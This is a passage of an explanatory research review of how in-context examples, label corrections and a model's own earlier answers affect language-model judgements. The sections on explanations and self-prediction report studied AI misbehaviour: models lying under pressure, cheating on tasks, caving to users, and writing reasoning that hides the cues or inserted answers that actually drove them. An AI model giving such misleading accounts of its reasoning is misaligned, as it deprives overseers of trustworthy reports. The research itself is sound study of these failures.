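| Share of example predictions that were wrong | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary examples | Llama-3.1-8B, with corrections | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary examples | Qwen2.5-7B, with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
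| 0% | 91.6 | 91.6 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| 25% | 91.2 | 90.7 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| 50% | 90.2 | 86.3 | 92.4 | 94.5 |
| 75% | 85.2 | 40.5 | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| 100% | 86.0 | 12.9 | 90.6 | 9.9 |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the corrections confused the models. The bottom row suggests that the models had learned to choose the label that had not been predicted. This rule fits all eight examples, because the prediction was wrong in each. With two equally common labels, guessing would score about 50, and always giving the same label would score about 33. A model that reversed every prediction would be right only where its first answer had been wrong, which would give Llama about 14 and Qwen about 9, close to their actual scores.

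In Krishna Kumar's study, eight inverted examples lowered the accuracy of a Llama model of the same size only to 37%. Reversal may be easier here because the prompt contains the label to reverse.

The worst results therefore come from examples that misrepresent how often the model is wrong. On film reviews, its first answer is right about nine times in ten, so examples in which it is always wrong mislead it about its accuracy. When at most a quarter of the predictions in the examples were wrong, the corrections usually made little difference.

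Example predictions sometimes helped on DBpedia, a dataset with 14 topics. When half of them were wrong, they raised Qwen's score from 74.1 to 81.4 and Llama's from 80.5 to 84.6. With so many topics, knowing that a prediction is wrong doesn't reveal the right answer, so the models may have learned from the examples which topics they tend to confuse.

### Learning from wins and losses

Feedback may also come as a reward. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, choose repeatedly between two slot machines. The prompt listed what each earlier play had paid. They then fitted a standard formula from psychology to its choices:

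new estimate = old estimate + α × (payout − old estimate).

The learning rate α determines how far one result moves the estimate of a machine's value. Schubert and colleagues fitted two rates, which came out at 0.87 for results better than expected and 0.10 for results worse than expected. Suppose the model values a machine at $0.25 per play. A payout of $0.50 would raise that to about $0.47, while no payout would lower it only to about $0.23.

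When the prompt also listed what the other machine would have paid, the pattern reversed for that machine, and bad results counted for more than good ones. In both cases, the model gave more weight to results that supported its choice. In another version, some lines of the history said that "someone else" had played. A single learning rate fitted those lines best, so good and bad results counted equally. For the model's own plays in that version, the learning rate was 0.35 for good results and 0.08 for bad ones.

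This resembles how models stick to an answer only if it is their own. But a habit of repeating earlier choices could also look like a tendency to ignore losses. The plays by someone else were split evenly between the two machines, so such a habit wouldn't show up in them. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process could have produced the learning rates they found.

The unequal rates may not be a fault. The researchers trained small networks from scratch to win as much as possible in such games, and the networks developed the same pattern. The study tested only one language model, Claude v1.3 from 2023, so the particular rates may not apply to current models.

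### Predicting which answers are right

A record of past results can help a model judge how much to trust an answer. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked models whether another model's answers to general-knowledge questions were right. Qwen3-32B judged 80.7% of Gemma3-27B's answers correctly. Always saying "right" would have scored almost as well, because Gemma answered 78.8% of the questions correctly.

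The researchers then added five similar past questions, with Gemma's answers and whether each was right. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose to 83.3%, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy fell from 16.6 to 11.9 percentage points. The smaller Qwen3-8B didn't improve. The record may have helped by showing which questions are hard rather than anything particular to Gemma, in which case another model's record might have worked equally well.

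Training on records of past results worked better than putting them in the prompt, at least for the smaller model. After training on the results of eight models, Qwen3-8B judged 83.6% of Gemma's answers correctly, with a confidence gap of only 2.9 points. Training on Gemma's results alone gave 79.6%, though with about an eighth as many examples.

Models were no better than other models at predicting their own accuracy. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B to predict which questions it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 78.2% of the time.

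### A model's record of its own behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, extended the question from correct answers to behaviour. They ran nine tests of behaviours such as lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and giving in to users on 12 models, including versions with and without reasoning. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, separately for each school or university subject. They then asked each model to predict its own rates.

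When the prompt only described the situation, the models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 means no relationship. When the prompt also gave a model its own measured rates in other situations, the correlation rose to 0.19.

A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, did better with the same record, at 0.28, a difference of about 0.10 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.19). This may be because Sonnet 4 was more capable than some of the models it was predicting, which included six small and medium-sized ones. But the models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's. Any benefit came from the contents of the record, and having produced the behaviour did not help the models predict it.

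Part of the gap may come from how models answer questions about themselves. Sonnet 4's advantage was largest in the test of lying under pressure (a correlation of 0.66 against 0.21), while the two were nearly equal in the tests of cheating and giving in to users. In separate comparisons without the record, Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general".

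## How does the model turn earlier examples and answers into a judgement?

Researchers have tried two ways of explaining how earlier examples and answers affect a model's judgement. Some treat the context as evidence and compare the model's answers with those that ideal reasoning about probabilities would give. Others look inside the network for the parts that carry an earlier label or answer forward to the next one.

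### Examples as evidence about the task

After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the next word that GPT-3 finds most likely is "Polish". The last line alone could continue in many other ways, but the first two suggest a list of nationalities. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, argue that models learn to make this kind of inference in pretraining. A biography usually follows one pattern throughout, so a model can predict its next word better once it has worked out the pattern. Labelled examples are then clues to which pattern, or task, the current text follows:

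P(answer | context) = the sum, over all possible tasks, of P(answer | task, context) × P(task | context).

Xie and colleagues proved that this can work in a simplified mathematical setting. A list of examples can make the task harder to identify because it doesn't read like ordinary text. A biography, for instance, would normally go from a nationality to an occupation, not to another person's name. They showed that the most likely answer still becomes the right one as examples accumulate, provided that each example reveals more about the task than the unusual jumps between examples obscure. The proof also assumes that the pretraining data included the task.

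Small networks trained on artificial text of this kind became more accurate when given more examples or longer ones, because the inputs are themselves evidence about the task. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that examples can help even when their labels are random. Larger networks did better than smaller ones that had predicted the training text equally well, which the theory doesn't explain.

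Under this account, we can calculate when inverted labels should win. Bayes' rule gives

odds of inversion after n examples = odds beforehand × (strength of each example)ⁿ,

where an example's strength is how many times more likely it is under inverted labels than under ordinary ones. Suppose that pretraining has made ordinary labels 99 times as likely as inverted ones. Suppose also that a quarter of labels are mistakes under either rule. A good review labelled Negative then has a probability of 0.25 under ordinary labelling and 0.75 under inverted labelling, so its strength is 3.

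| Inverted examples | Odds of inversion | Probability of inversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 6,561 to 99 | 0.99 |

Every example adds the same 1.1 to the log-odds, but inversion only becomes the more likely explanation at the fifth.

The account is hard to refute because almost any tipping point is compatible with some prior. Prior odds of 9,999 to 1 would move the tipping point to the ninth example, and weaker examples would move it later. Testing the account therefore requires a prediction that holds whatever the prior is.

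### Tests with coin flips

One such prediction is that the order of the examples shouldn't matter, because multiplying the odds in a different order gives the same result. Lu and colleagues' experiments on example order are evidence against this. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a related prediction, the martingale property.

Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin and gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the next one. It then makes up 49 more flips by sampling from its own predictions, and predicts the hundredth. The invented flips contain no information about the coin. Averaged over many such runs, the prediction for the hundredth flip should therefore still be 0.6:

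P(flip n+1 is heads | first n flips) = P(flip n+k is heads | first n flips).

A model's own earlier judgement is weak evidence for the same reason. If its average prediction drifts, the model is treating its own output as new evidence.

Falck and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. After 50 real flips, most of the models passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed with two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. The researchers acknowledge that long runs are a harsh test. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip would have a 22% chance of doing so within 25 flips and a 63% chance within 100.

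The failures on other data are harder to discount, because the invented runs were only half as long as the real data. Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, agree that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference, but they measure how far models depart from it. They gave two Qwen2.5 models sequences of 256 zeros and ones and compared the models' predictions for the next digit with the ideal ones, measuring the difference in bits (a fair coin flip carries one bit). The predictions were worse than the ideal by 0.020 bits per digit for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for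 the 14-billion-parameter model, after a small adjustment that kept every probability above zero.

The predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies of the digits. The difference was largest after only a few digits, when raw frequencies give zero probability to any digit that hasn't appeared yet. After 256 digits, simple counting is nearly ideal too, so a low penalty there is easy to achieve. Even if the average penalty on strings of digits is small, the order of examples could still have a large effect on a borderline verdict.

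More recent models still depart from the ideal. In *BayesBench* (2026), models usually moved their predictions in the right direction over 100 coin flips, but smaller models often stayed too close to one half and larger ones were frequently too confident. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models without reasoning couldn't reliably calculate even simple Bayesian answers. With reasoning turned on, all three models it compared came much closer to the ideal, and Gemma-4-31B mostly updated consistently over up to 10 experiments. But a model that reasons can write out the calculation, so this improvement doesn't show that the network does something similar when it answers without reasoning.

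### Predicting the tipping point

If models only approximate Bayesian reasoning, a simple formula might still predict their answers. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose one that covers both examples and activation steering. In activation steering, researchers add a chosen set of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal state to push its behaviour in some direction. Their equation is

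log-odds of the demonstrated behaviour = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α).

Here b is the prior log-odds, m is the strength of the steering and N is the number of examples. The constant a measures the effect of steering, and γ measures the effect of examples. The constant α sets how much less each further example counts. When α is zero, all examples count equally, as in the calculation above.

The earlier numbers give b = −4.6 and γ = 1.1, so the answer changes at the fifth example if α is 0 and at the eighteenth if α is 0.5. With α at 0.5, steering that adds 2 to the log-odds would make the answer change at the sixth example instead. If α were close to 1, the number of examples would be almost irrelevant, as in Temkit's study, where 50 earlier exchanges had about the same effect as five.

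Bigelow and colleagues mainly tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with up to 128 examples of answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist's. They also gave it sentences of financial news in which the labels Positive, Neutral and Negative had swapped meanings. They fitted the equation's constants at some steering strengths, then used it to predict the probability of the demonstrated answer at others. For the swapped labels, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.96. The model needed many more examples to adopt these labels than to adopt a persona.

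This is good evidence that the effects of examples and steering roughly add in log-odds. For the personas, the equation also predicted how many examples were needed to change the answer, with a correlation of 0.97. A developer could use such predictions to estimate when a long prompt will change a model's behaviour.

The fit is weaker evidence that the model holds beliefs about tasks and updates them by Bayes' rule. Any process that adds up contributions and converts the total into a probability would produce a similar S-shaped curve, including one that only counts labels. The researchers also inferred the prior from the behaviour that the equation was meant to explain. They describe steering as a change in the prior, but the equation would be the same if steering added a fixed amount of evidence. Including α also departs from the simplest Bayesian account, in which the tenth independent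 example counts as much as the first.

A correlation of 0.96 is also weak evidence about individual prompts, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 randomly chosen sets of examples. Averaging hides the effects of which examples were chosen and what order they were in. Predictions that were all 10 percentage points too low could still correlate perfectly with the results. The equation also fails when steering is very strong, because the model's answers move towards chance. In another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

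### How the network uses example labels

The equation describes what a model does but not how the network does it. At each token, the network holds a list of numbers, called its internal state, which each layer updates in turn. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from the states at earlier tokens to the states at later ones. In standard language models, an earlier label can affect the answer only through these heads.

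*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If token A came just before token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. The paper argues that these heads also play a major role in less literal kinds of in-context learning.

*Label Words are Anchors* (2023) proposes that the early layers gather information about each example at its label, and that the later layers draw on the labels to form the answer. Liu's patching experiment is compatible with this, since copying the output of three attention layers was enough to undo the effect of identical labels.

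Researchers also found internal states that represent the task as a whole, known as task vectors or function vectors. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified the heads in GPT-J that contribute most to these vectors, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. These heads attended most strongly to the answers in the examples. Some, but not all, also behaved as induction heads on repeated random tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) likewise treats function vector heads and induction heads as distinct, although it finds a correlation between them.

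### Answers that change in the later layers

*Overthinking the Truth* looks for the layers at which inverted labels take effect. As Liu later did, the researchers estimated what the model would answer if it stopped at each layer. The early layers gave similarly accurate answers whether the labels were correct or inverted. At a certain depth, accuracy in the two cases diverged, and further layers made the answers worse if the labels were inverted. In GPT-J, this divergence happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

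The researchers next switched off parts of GPT-J after layer 16. The table shows its average accuracy on 14 datasets, scored against the true labels.

| Parts switched off after layer 16 | Correct labels | Inverted labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 37.4% |
| Everything | 64.0% | 47.7% |
| Attention heads only | 64.5% | 47.6% |

Attention heads in the later layers therefore account for nearly all of this improvement. The researchers found five heads that attend to the false labels of similar examples and make the model more likely to repeat them. Removing these heads reduced the accuracy gap between correct and inverted labels by 38.9% on average, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were correct. The researchers chose the heads using a separate toy task, so the result isn't just due to fitting the 14 datasets.

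The table only partly supports their conjecture that the model computes the right answer and then imitates the wrong one. Inverted labels lowered accuracy by 28 points in the full model and by 16 points with everything after layer 16 switched off, so more than half of the drop had occurred by that layer. In the larger GPT-NeoX, switching off late layers improved accuracy with inverted labels by less than one point.

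The early answers also seem to depend on what the labels ordinarily mean. When the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" for film reviews, the early layers no longer did better than guessing. This suggests that the early answers reflect the model's prior, which the later layers partly override with the rule in the examples.

### The effect of a single Yes or No

Those experiments concern examples that someone else has labelled. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied what happens inside a model after one of its own answers. The study covers 22 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and inspect) from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters.

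Armstrong chose 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes and politicians, and wrote six yes/no questions for each type of subject. Pairing the questions about each subject in both orders gave 3,600 ordered pairs. Each conversation contained the first question, an answer that Armstrong supplied in the model's role, and the second question. The supplied answer was "Yes" in one version of the conversation and "No" in the other. The two versions were otherwise identical, so any difference in the response to the second question must have come from that one token.

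Armstrong calls the difference the coupling:

coupling = log-odds of Yes to question 2 after a Yes to question 1 − log-odds of Yes to question 2 after a No to question 1.

Suppose a model gives "Is chess mainly a hobby?" a 0.60 probability of Yes after answering Yes to "Is chess a sport?", and 0.75 after answering No. The log-odds are 0.41 and 1.10, so the coupling, which is the first minus the second, is −0.69. In 21 of the models, the first answer changed the probability of Yes to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the average change was 71 points.

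In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, more than half of the pairs had negative coupling, meaning that an earlier Yes made another Yes less likely. In all three base models, however, most pairs had positive coupling. Armstrong calls the effect "self-commitment", which is a little misleading if it suggests that models simply try to agree with themselves.

Some of this influence may be reasonable. If a tomato is a fruit, it is less likely to be a vegetable. The main prompt also told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. Someone who considers most lawyers honest probably considers them trustworthy too, so the first answer is evidence about the person the model is imitating. Six of the models also answered as a helpful assistant. This justification is weaker in that role, but they still showed coupling.

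### Removing the effect

To find how the answer affects the network's internal state, Armstrong subtracted the state at the word "No" from the state at the word "Yes" for each question. The result is a direction in the space of possible internal states. The similarity between two questions' directions helped predict their coupling, with rank correlations from 0.43 to 0.85 across the models. It still helped, though less, after Armstrong allowed for similarities in the questions' wording and in the model's state before it answered.

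Armstrong then averaged the directions over many questions to get one shared direction for each layer. To remove it, the program changed the internal state at every token, across the layers where later tokens pick up the first answer:

new state = old state − (component along the shared direction − its average in ordinary text) × shared direction.

Suppose the component is 5 after Yes, −3 after No and 1 in ordinary text. The change sets it to 1 in both conversations, so they no longer differ along this direction. Everything at right angles to the direction stays the same.

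Removing the direction left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, even when Armstrong grouped the questions by how confident the model was. Removing a random direction left at least 75%. Armstrong estimated the direction from one set of subjects and measured the coupling on others, so the direction isn't specific to particular subjects such as chess or tomatoes.

Little of the coupling depended on the particular question. When Armstrong transferred only the question-specific part of the difference from the Yes conversation to the No conversation, the transfer reproduced at most 16% of the coupling. This result is more informative than the finding that removing the average difference between Yes and No removes much of the effect of changing Yes to No, which is less surprising.

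The removal also affects the tokens of the second question, where the model is preparing its new answer, so it could weaken the model's tendency towards Yes or No in its new answer as well as its memory of the old one. Changing only the first answer's token at a single layer was much less effective in most of the instruction-tuned models. Armstrong attributes this to later tokens having already picked up part of the information by that layer.

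### Side effects

Removing the direction from every token makes some models worse at predicting ordinary text. Armstrong measured this with perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. Perplexity rose by no more than 9% in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, but by 44% to 86% in three Qwen3 models. In Gemma-2-27B it became 15 times as high, and the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell by 23 points.

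Most of this damage came from the first token of the text. Many models give that token a large share of their attention, whatever it is, and depend on unusually large values in its internal state. Leaving this token unchanged limited the rise in perplexity to 1.3% in 18 models and 10% in Gemma-2-27B, and removing coupling still worked about as well as before.

Some models also changed their answers to questions with no answer before them. Even when the first token was left alone, Qwen3-1.7B kept only 60% of these answers and Qwen3-4B kept 66%, although 16 of the 19 models kept at least 90%. As Armstrong acknowledges, the shared direction therefore carries part of the model's general tendency to answer yes or no, as well as a memory of an earlier answer.

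### Why the same trace has different effects

All the models had a shared direction, but they differed in how it affected their later answers, including how many attention heads were involved. Armstrong ranked the heads by their estimated influence and copied the output of the top ten from the Yes conversation into the No conversation. This reproduced all of the coupling in the three smallest instruction-tuned models and the base models. It usually reproduced 41% to 79% in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and only 28% and 40% in the two largest. Part of this trend may be because ten heads are a smaller share of the total in larger models.

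Further training also changed how models responded to the shared direction. In most of the models, Armstrong added a fixed-size push towards its Yes side and measured how the answer to the second question changed. The table shows how often the push made Yes less likely in three base models and the instruction-tuned models built on them.

| Base model | Before further training | After further training |
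|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, first release | 0% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B, 2507 release | 0% | 96% |

The last two rows start from the same base model, so the difference between 14% and 96% must come from the later training. With only three base models, it is hard to tell which parts of that training matter. The response to this push also helped predict the coupling in nearly all the models, but the strength of the first answer's trace did not. Whether an earlier Yes encourages or discourages another Yes therefore seems to depend mainly on the second question.

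In Armstrong's experiment, the same steering could raise the probability of Yes for one question and lower it for another. This complicates the idea that steering changes a single prior, because in Bigelow and colleagues' equation a given amount of steering always shifts the log-odds by the same amount.

Changing the system prompt, the instruction at the start of the conversation, reversed the effect in one model, the 2507 release of Qwen3-4B. When it answered as a survey respondent, 12% of the pairs had positive coupling, compared with 81% when it answered as a helpful assistant. The ten heads that had carried the effect under the survey prompt worked against it under the assistant prompt. In the other five models that Armstrong tested this way, mostly the same heads mattered under both prompts.

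All these results concern one-word answers to short questions, with reasoning turned off in the models that have it. Armstrong also inserted the first answers, including some that the model would not have given. Answers that the model generates itself, scores on a scale, or verdicts with explanations might affect the model differently. Armstrong did not test whether removing the direction harms tasks in which a model should stay consistent with its earlier answers.

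## What can input–output experiments not show?

Comparing a model's answers to different prompts can show that an earlier verdict affected a new one, but often not how. The result may also depend on details unrelated to the verdict, such as the order of the options in a question.

### Two methods that give the same answers

Suppose a prompt contains four football results with arbitrary labels, with the home team's goals first. The results 4–1 and 5–0 are labelled foo, and 0–1 and 1–2 are labelled bar. A model might learn that foo means a home win. Or it might copy the label of the most similar example, measuring similarity by adding up the differences in each team's goals.

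| New result | Answer from the rule | Answer from copying |
|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | foo | foo |
| 3–0 | foo | foo |
| 1–3 | bar | bar |
| 0–3 | bar | bar |
| 4–5 | bar | foo (4–1 is closest) |

A model that only copies would label the first four results correctly without having learned the rule. Copying and the rule give different answers for 4–5. If the model answers bar, it isn't copying in this way. If it answers foo, it may be copying, or it may have learned that foo means at least three home goals, which also fits the whole column. Some other method will fit all the results, however many we add.

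Experimenters only have to rule out the plausible alternatives, as Matsutani and colleagues did when they scrambled the walk across the grid of fruits to test for elimination. Copying from similar examples is one plausible alternative, since *Overthinking the Truth* found attention heads in GPT-J that do something like it. The difference between two methods has no practical effect while they agree on every item a developer meets, but it matters when the items change.

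Asking the model which method it used may not help. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what researchers found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One part of the network worked like a lookup table for adding "something near 36 to something near 60", while other parts did the calculation. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, which gives the same answer.

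### Information that doesn't reach the answer

A model can answer badly even though its internal state contains the information it needs. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions (trained further to act as assistants) whether German texts came from a person or an AI. The texts were students' chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Laubrock also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal state as input.

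The probes and the models' own log-odds can be compared by how often each scores a random AI text as more likely to be AI writing than a random human text. Guessing would be right half the time. Laubrock's median scores for the probes correspond to about 83% for chats, 97% for newspapers and over 99% for textbooks. The models' log-odds were often near 50% and sometimes well below it. The post-trained Qwen3-8B ordered only about 24% of the newspaper pairs correctly, so it usually gave the human text the higher AI score. The final verdicts would not have shown this, because in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same verdict on more than 95% of the texts.

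Laubrock then placed 2, 8 or 16 correctly labelled texts, half written by humans and half by AI, before the text the model had to judge. Two examples hardly helped. Sixteen reliably improved the scores in 8 of 11 conditions with chats and 4 of 6 with textbook summaries. The table shows some of the chat scores as the share of pairs put in the right order.

| Model | No examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
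| Gemma 3 4B, base | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B, post-trained | 31% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 32% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 29% | 45% |

Laubrock argues that the examples showed the models which features go with which label, rather than giving them a new ability. Most of the post-trained models had treated long words and nouns as signs of AI writing, although the AI messages in these chats relied more on verbs than the human ones did. The examples only partly corrected this, and in all five comparisons the post-trained model still did worse than its base model after 16 examples.

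The probe results don't establish that the models had identified which texts were AI-written. The probes may have picked up differences in vocabulary that the models never connect with AI authorship. A classifier that only counted words, without a language model, did at least as well as the probes. When Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper texts and applied them to the chats, the probes tended to rank the chats in the wrong order.

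Laubrock's other test is more convincing. It used negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", whose truth depends on a fact about the world. The probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected this. A low few-shot score on such a task shows that the model didn't use the information in its answer, but not that the information was missing.

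### Explanations that leave out the cause

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can leave out the influence of labelled examples. In their experiment, as described in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), the right answer to every example question was (A), and the models then wrote reasoning that justified (A) for a new question. According to Barez and colleagues, the models were GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, their explanations never mentioned the pattern, and biases towards wrong answers lowered accuracy by up to 36%. Chua and colleagues later read 1,040 answers that followed some bias in the prompt, and for most kinds of bias, none of the explanations mentioned it.

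Reasoning models mention a cue's influence more often than other models do, but how much more often depends on the cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, selected cases in which a cue had changed a model's answer, then used another model to judge whether the reasoning mentioned the cue's influence.

| Cue | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
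| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% |
| Black squares beside the right answers in the examples | 17% | 35% | 25% |
| A wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% |

For models without reasoning training, the best rates were 13%, 3% and 0%. In another test, one of the examples contained the test question with a wrong label. Gemini's reasoning model admitted that influence 49% of the time, compared with 2% for the best model without reasoning training. These models were therefore much worse at reporting the effect of an answer attributed to themselves. That kind of cue can also have a strong effect. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) compared three kinds of hint in three small models and reports that an inserted answer most often led them to argue for it.

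In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 newer open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions. Some prompts hinted at an answer by claiming that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When models switched to that answer, they acknowledged the hint in their reasoning only 35.5% of the time. The rate was 53.9% when the hint was a professor's opinion and 79.4% when it was an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access.

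There are two reasons to doubt this ranking. A second scoring method, which first searched for phrases such as "previous conversation", gave rates of 68.6% for earlier answers and 97.3% for professors. The claimed earlier answer also changed only about 11% of answers. Chua and Evans found that models switch answers 1% to 5% of the time for no particular reason, and in those cases the model has no influence to admit. These accidental switches would make up a larger share of all switches when the hint is weak.

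Findings also depend on which text the experimenter reads and where the cue arrives. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in the user-visible reply. In 0.5%, it mentioned the hint only in the reply. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences. All 15 were more likely to write that they were tailoring the answer when this information came in the user's message than when the same text came from a tool. An agent often receives earlier verdicts through tools, so its reasoning may not reliably show their influence.

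Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being false, because any short account of a network's computation has to leave things out. They replaced explanations that didn't mention a hint with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so those explanations had contributed to the answers. When they sampled 16 explanations for each question, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor in the hint at least once in nearly 90% of cases.

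The last result is only partly reassuring. A model that mentioned the professor in 13% of its explanations would do so at least once in 16 independent attempts about 89% of the time, but someone who read a single explanation would usually see no mention of the hint. Taking more samples also made little difference when the hint came from black squares or hidden data about the question.

Input–output experiments help when a model's explanations are unreliable, because they can detect influences missing from those explanations. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Biases in the Blind Spot* for decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Their program looks for features that change a model's decisions but don't appear in its reasoning. Across seven models, it found several biases that researchers hadn't known about, including one concerning the formality of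 an applicant's writing.

### Histories that the model didn't write

When an experimenter writes a model's earlier answers, the model might treat them differently from its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept only questions on which a model consistently chose the same option, then inserted text in the model's role that supported the other option. The text was either a complete earlier reply or the beginning of an answer or of the reasoning.

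When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether it had written the inserted text, it correctly said no in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on the type of insertion. It never denied writing text that it had written. But it often abandoned the position in the inserted text without recognising that it hadn't written it. This happened in 28% of cases when the insertion was a complete earlier reply, the type most like a prediction history.

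Models seldom mention unprompted that one of their replies has been replaced. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues replaced one of the model's replies in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement. The cues that reveal an insertion can also be trivial. In one test, the software had added hidden formatting tags to some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the text.

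A model can react to text it didn't write without reporting it, so asking whether it noticed an insertion can't rule out an effect on its confidence. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five instruction-tuned models read replies that they or the others had written. Each model was more certain about the next token when reading its own reply. This difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size. Using patching, they also found that when Llama-3.1-70B reports that text was inserted, it compares the text with a plan stored earlier in the conversation. That comparison doesn't depend on the internal signal of surprise that helps make the model less certain.

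In Kumaran and colleagues' test with even numbers, the wrong first answers were inserted and the right ones were Gemma's own, so the two groups differed in authorship as well as correctness. The errors were easy to spot, so authorship probably explains little of the result. One-word answers, like those in Armstrong's experiment, also contain hardly any style for a model to recognise.

Experimenters can avoid the problem for questions that a model answers differently from run to run. If it gives Yes a probability of 0.6, 100 separate runs will produce about 60 Yes answers and 40 No answers. The model generates all of these answers itself, and chance alone decides which answer each run gets, so experimenters can compare the runs as in a randomised experiment. This doesn't work for answers that the model almost never gives, such as obvious mistakes.

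### Wording, format and familiar material

Small changes to a prompt can produce differences as large as the effect under study. In Laubrock's experiment, the base model OLMo 2 called 89% of the chats AI-written when the question named the two options in one order and none when the order was reversed. Post-training lowered the models' scores on average with each of the three versions of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version showed a decline with all three. A researcher who tested one model with one prompt could easily have reported the opposite result.

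Effects can also disappear when a task is too easy. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tamba on position bias, the tendency to favour an option because of its place in the list. In four commercial models, the bias was statistically detectable only when their accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models were right so often that the order could rarely change an answer. Scoring can also hide effects, as with Temkit's unreadable answers and Krishna Kumar's measure that is always zero.

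If a test's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answers regardless of the examples, which would make inverted labels seem to have less effect than they do. The training data may also have included descriptions of the experiment. Chua and Evans worried that published work had made the black-square cue familiar, so they repeated the test with white squares and got similar results. Laubrock used unpublished chat messages that students had written for the study. Laubrock can't share those messages, so nobody else can repeat that part of the work, but the negated statements are public, which partly makes up for this.

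### From small models to current ones

Many of the detailed experiments use open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Before the main study, Laubrock had four commercial models judge the chat messages and state their confidence. The table shows how often the models' confidence ranked a human message and an AI message in the right order, using the worst and best of five prompt versions.

| Model | Right order, worst prompt | Right order, best prompt |
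|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 34% |

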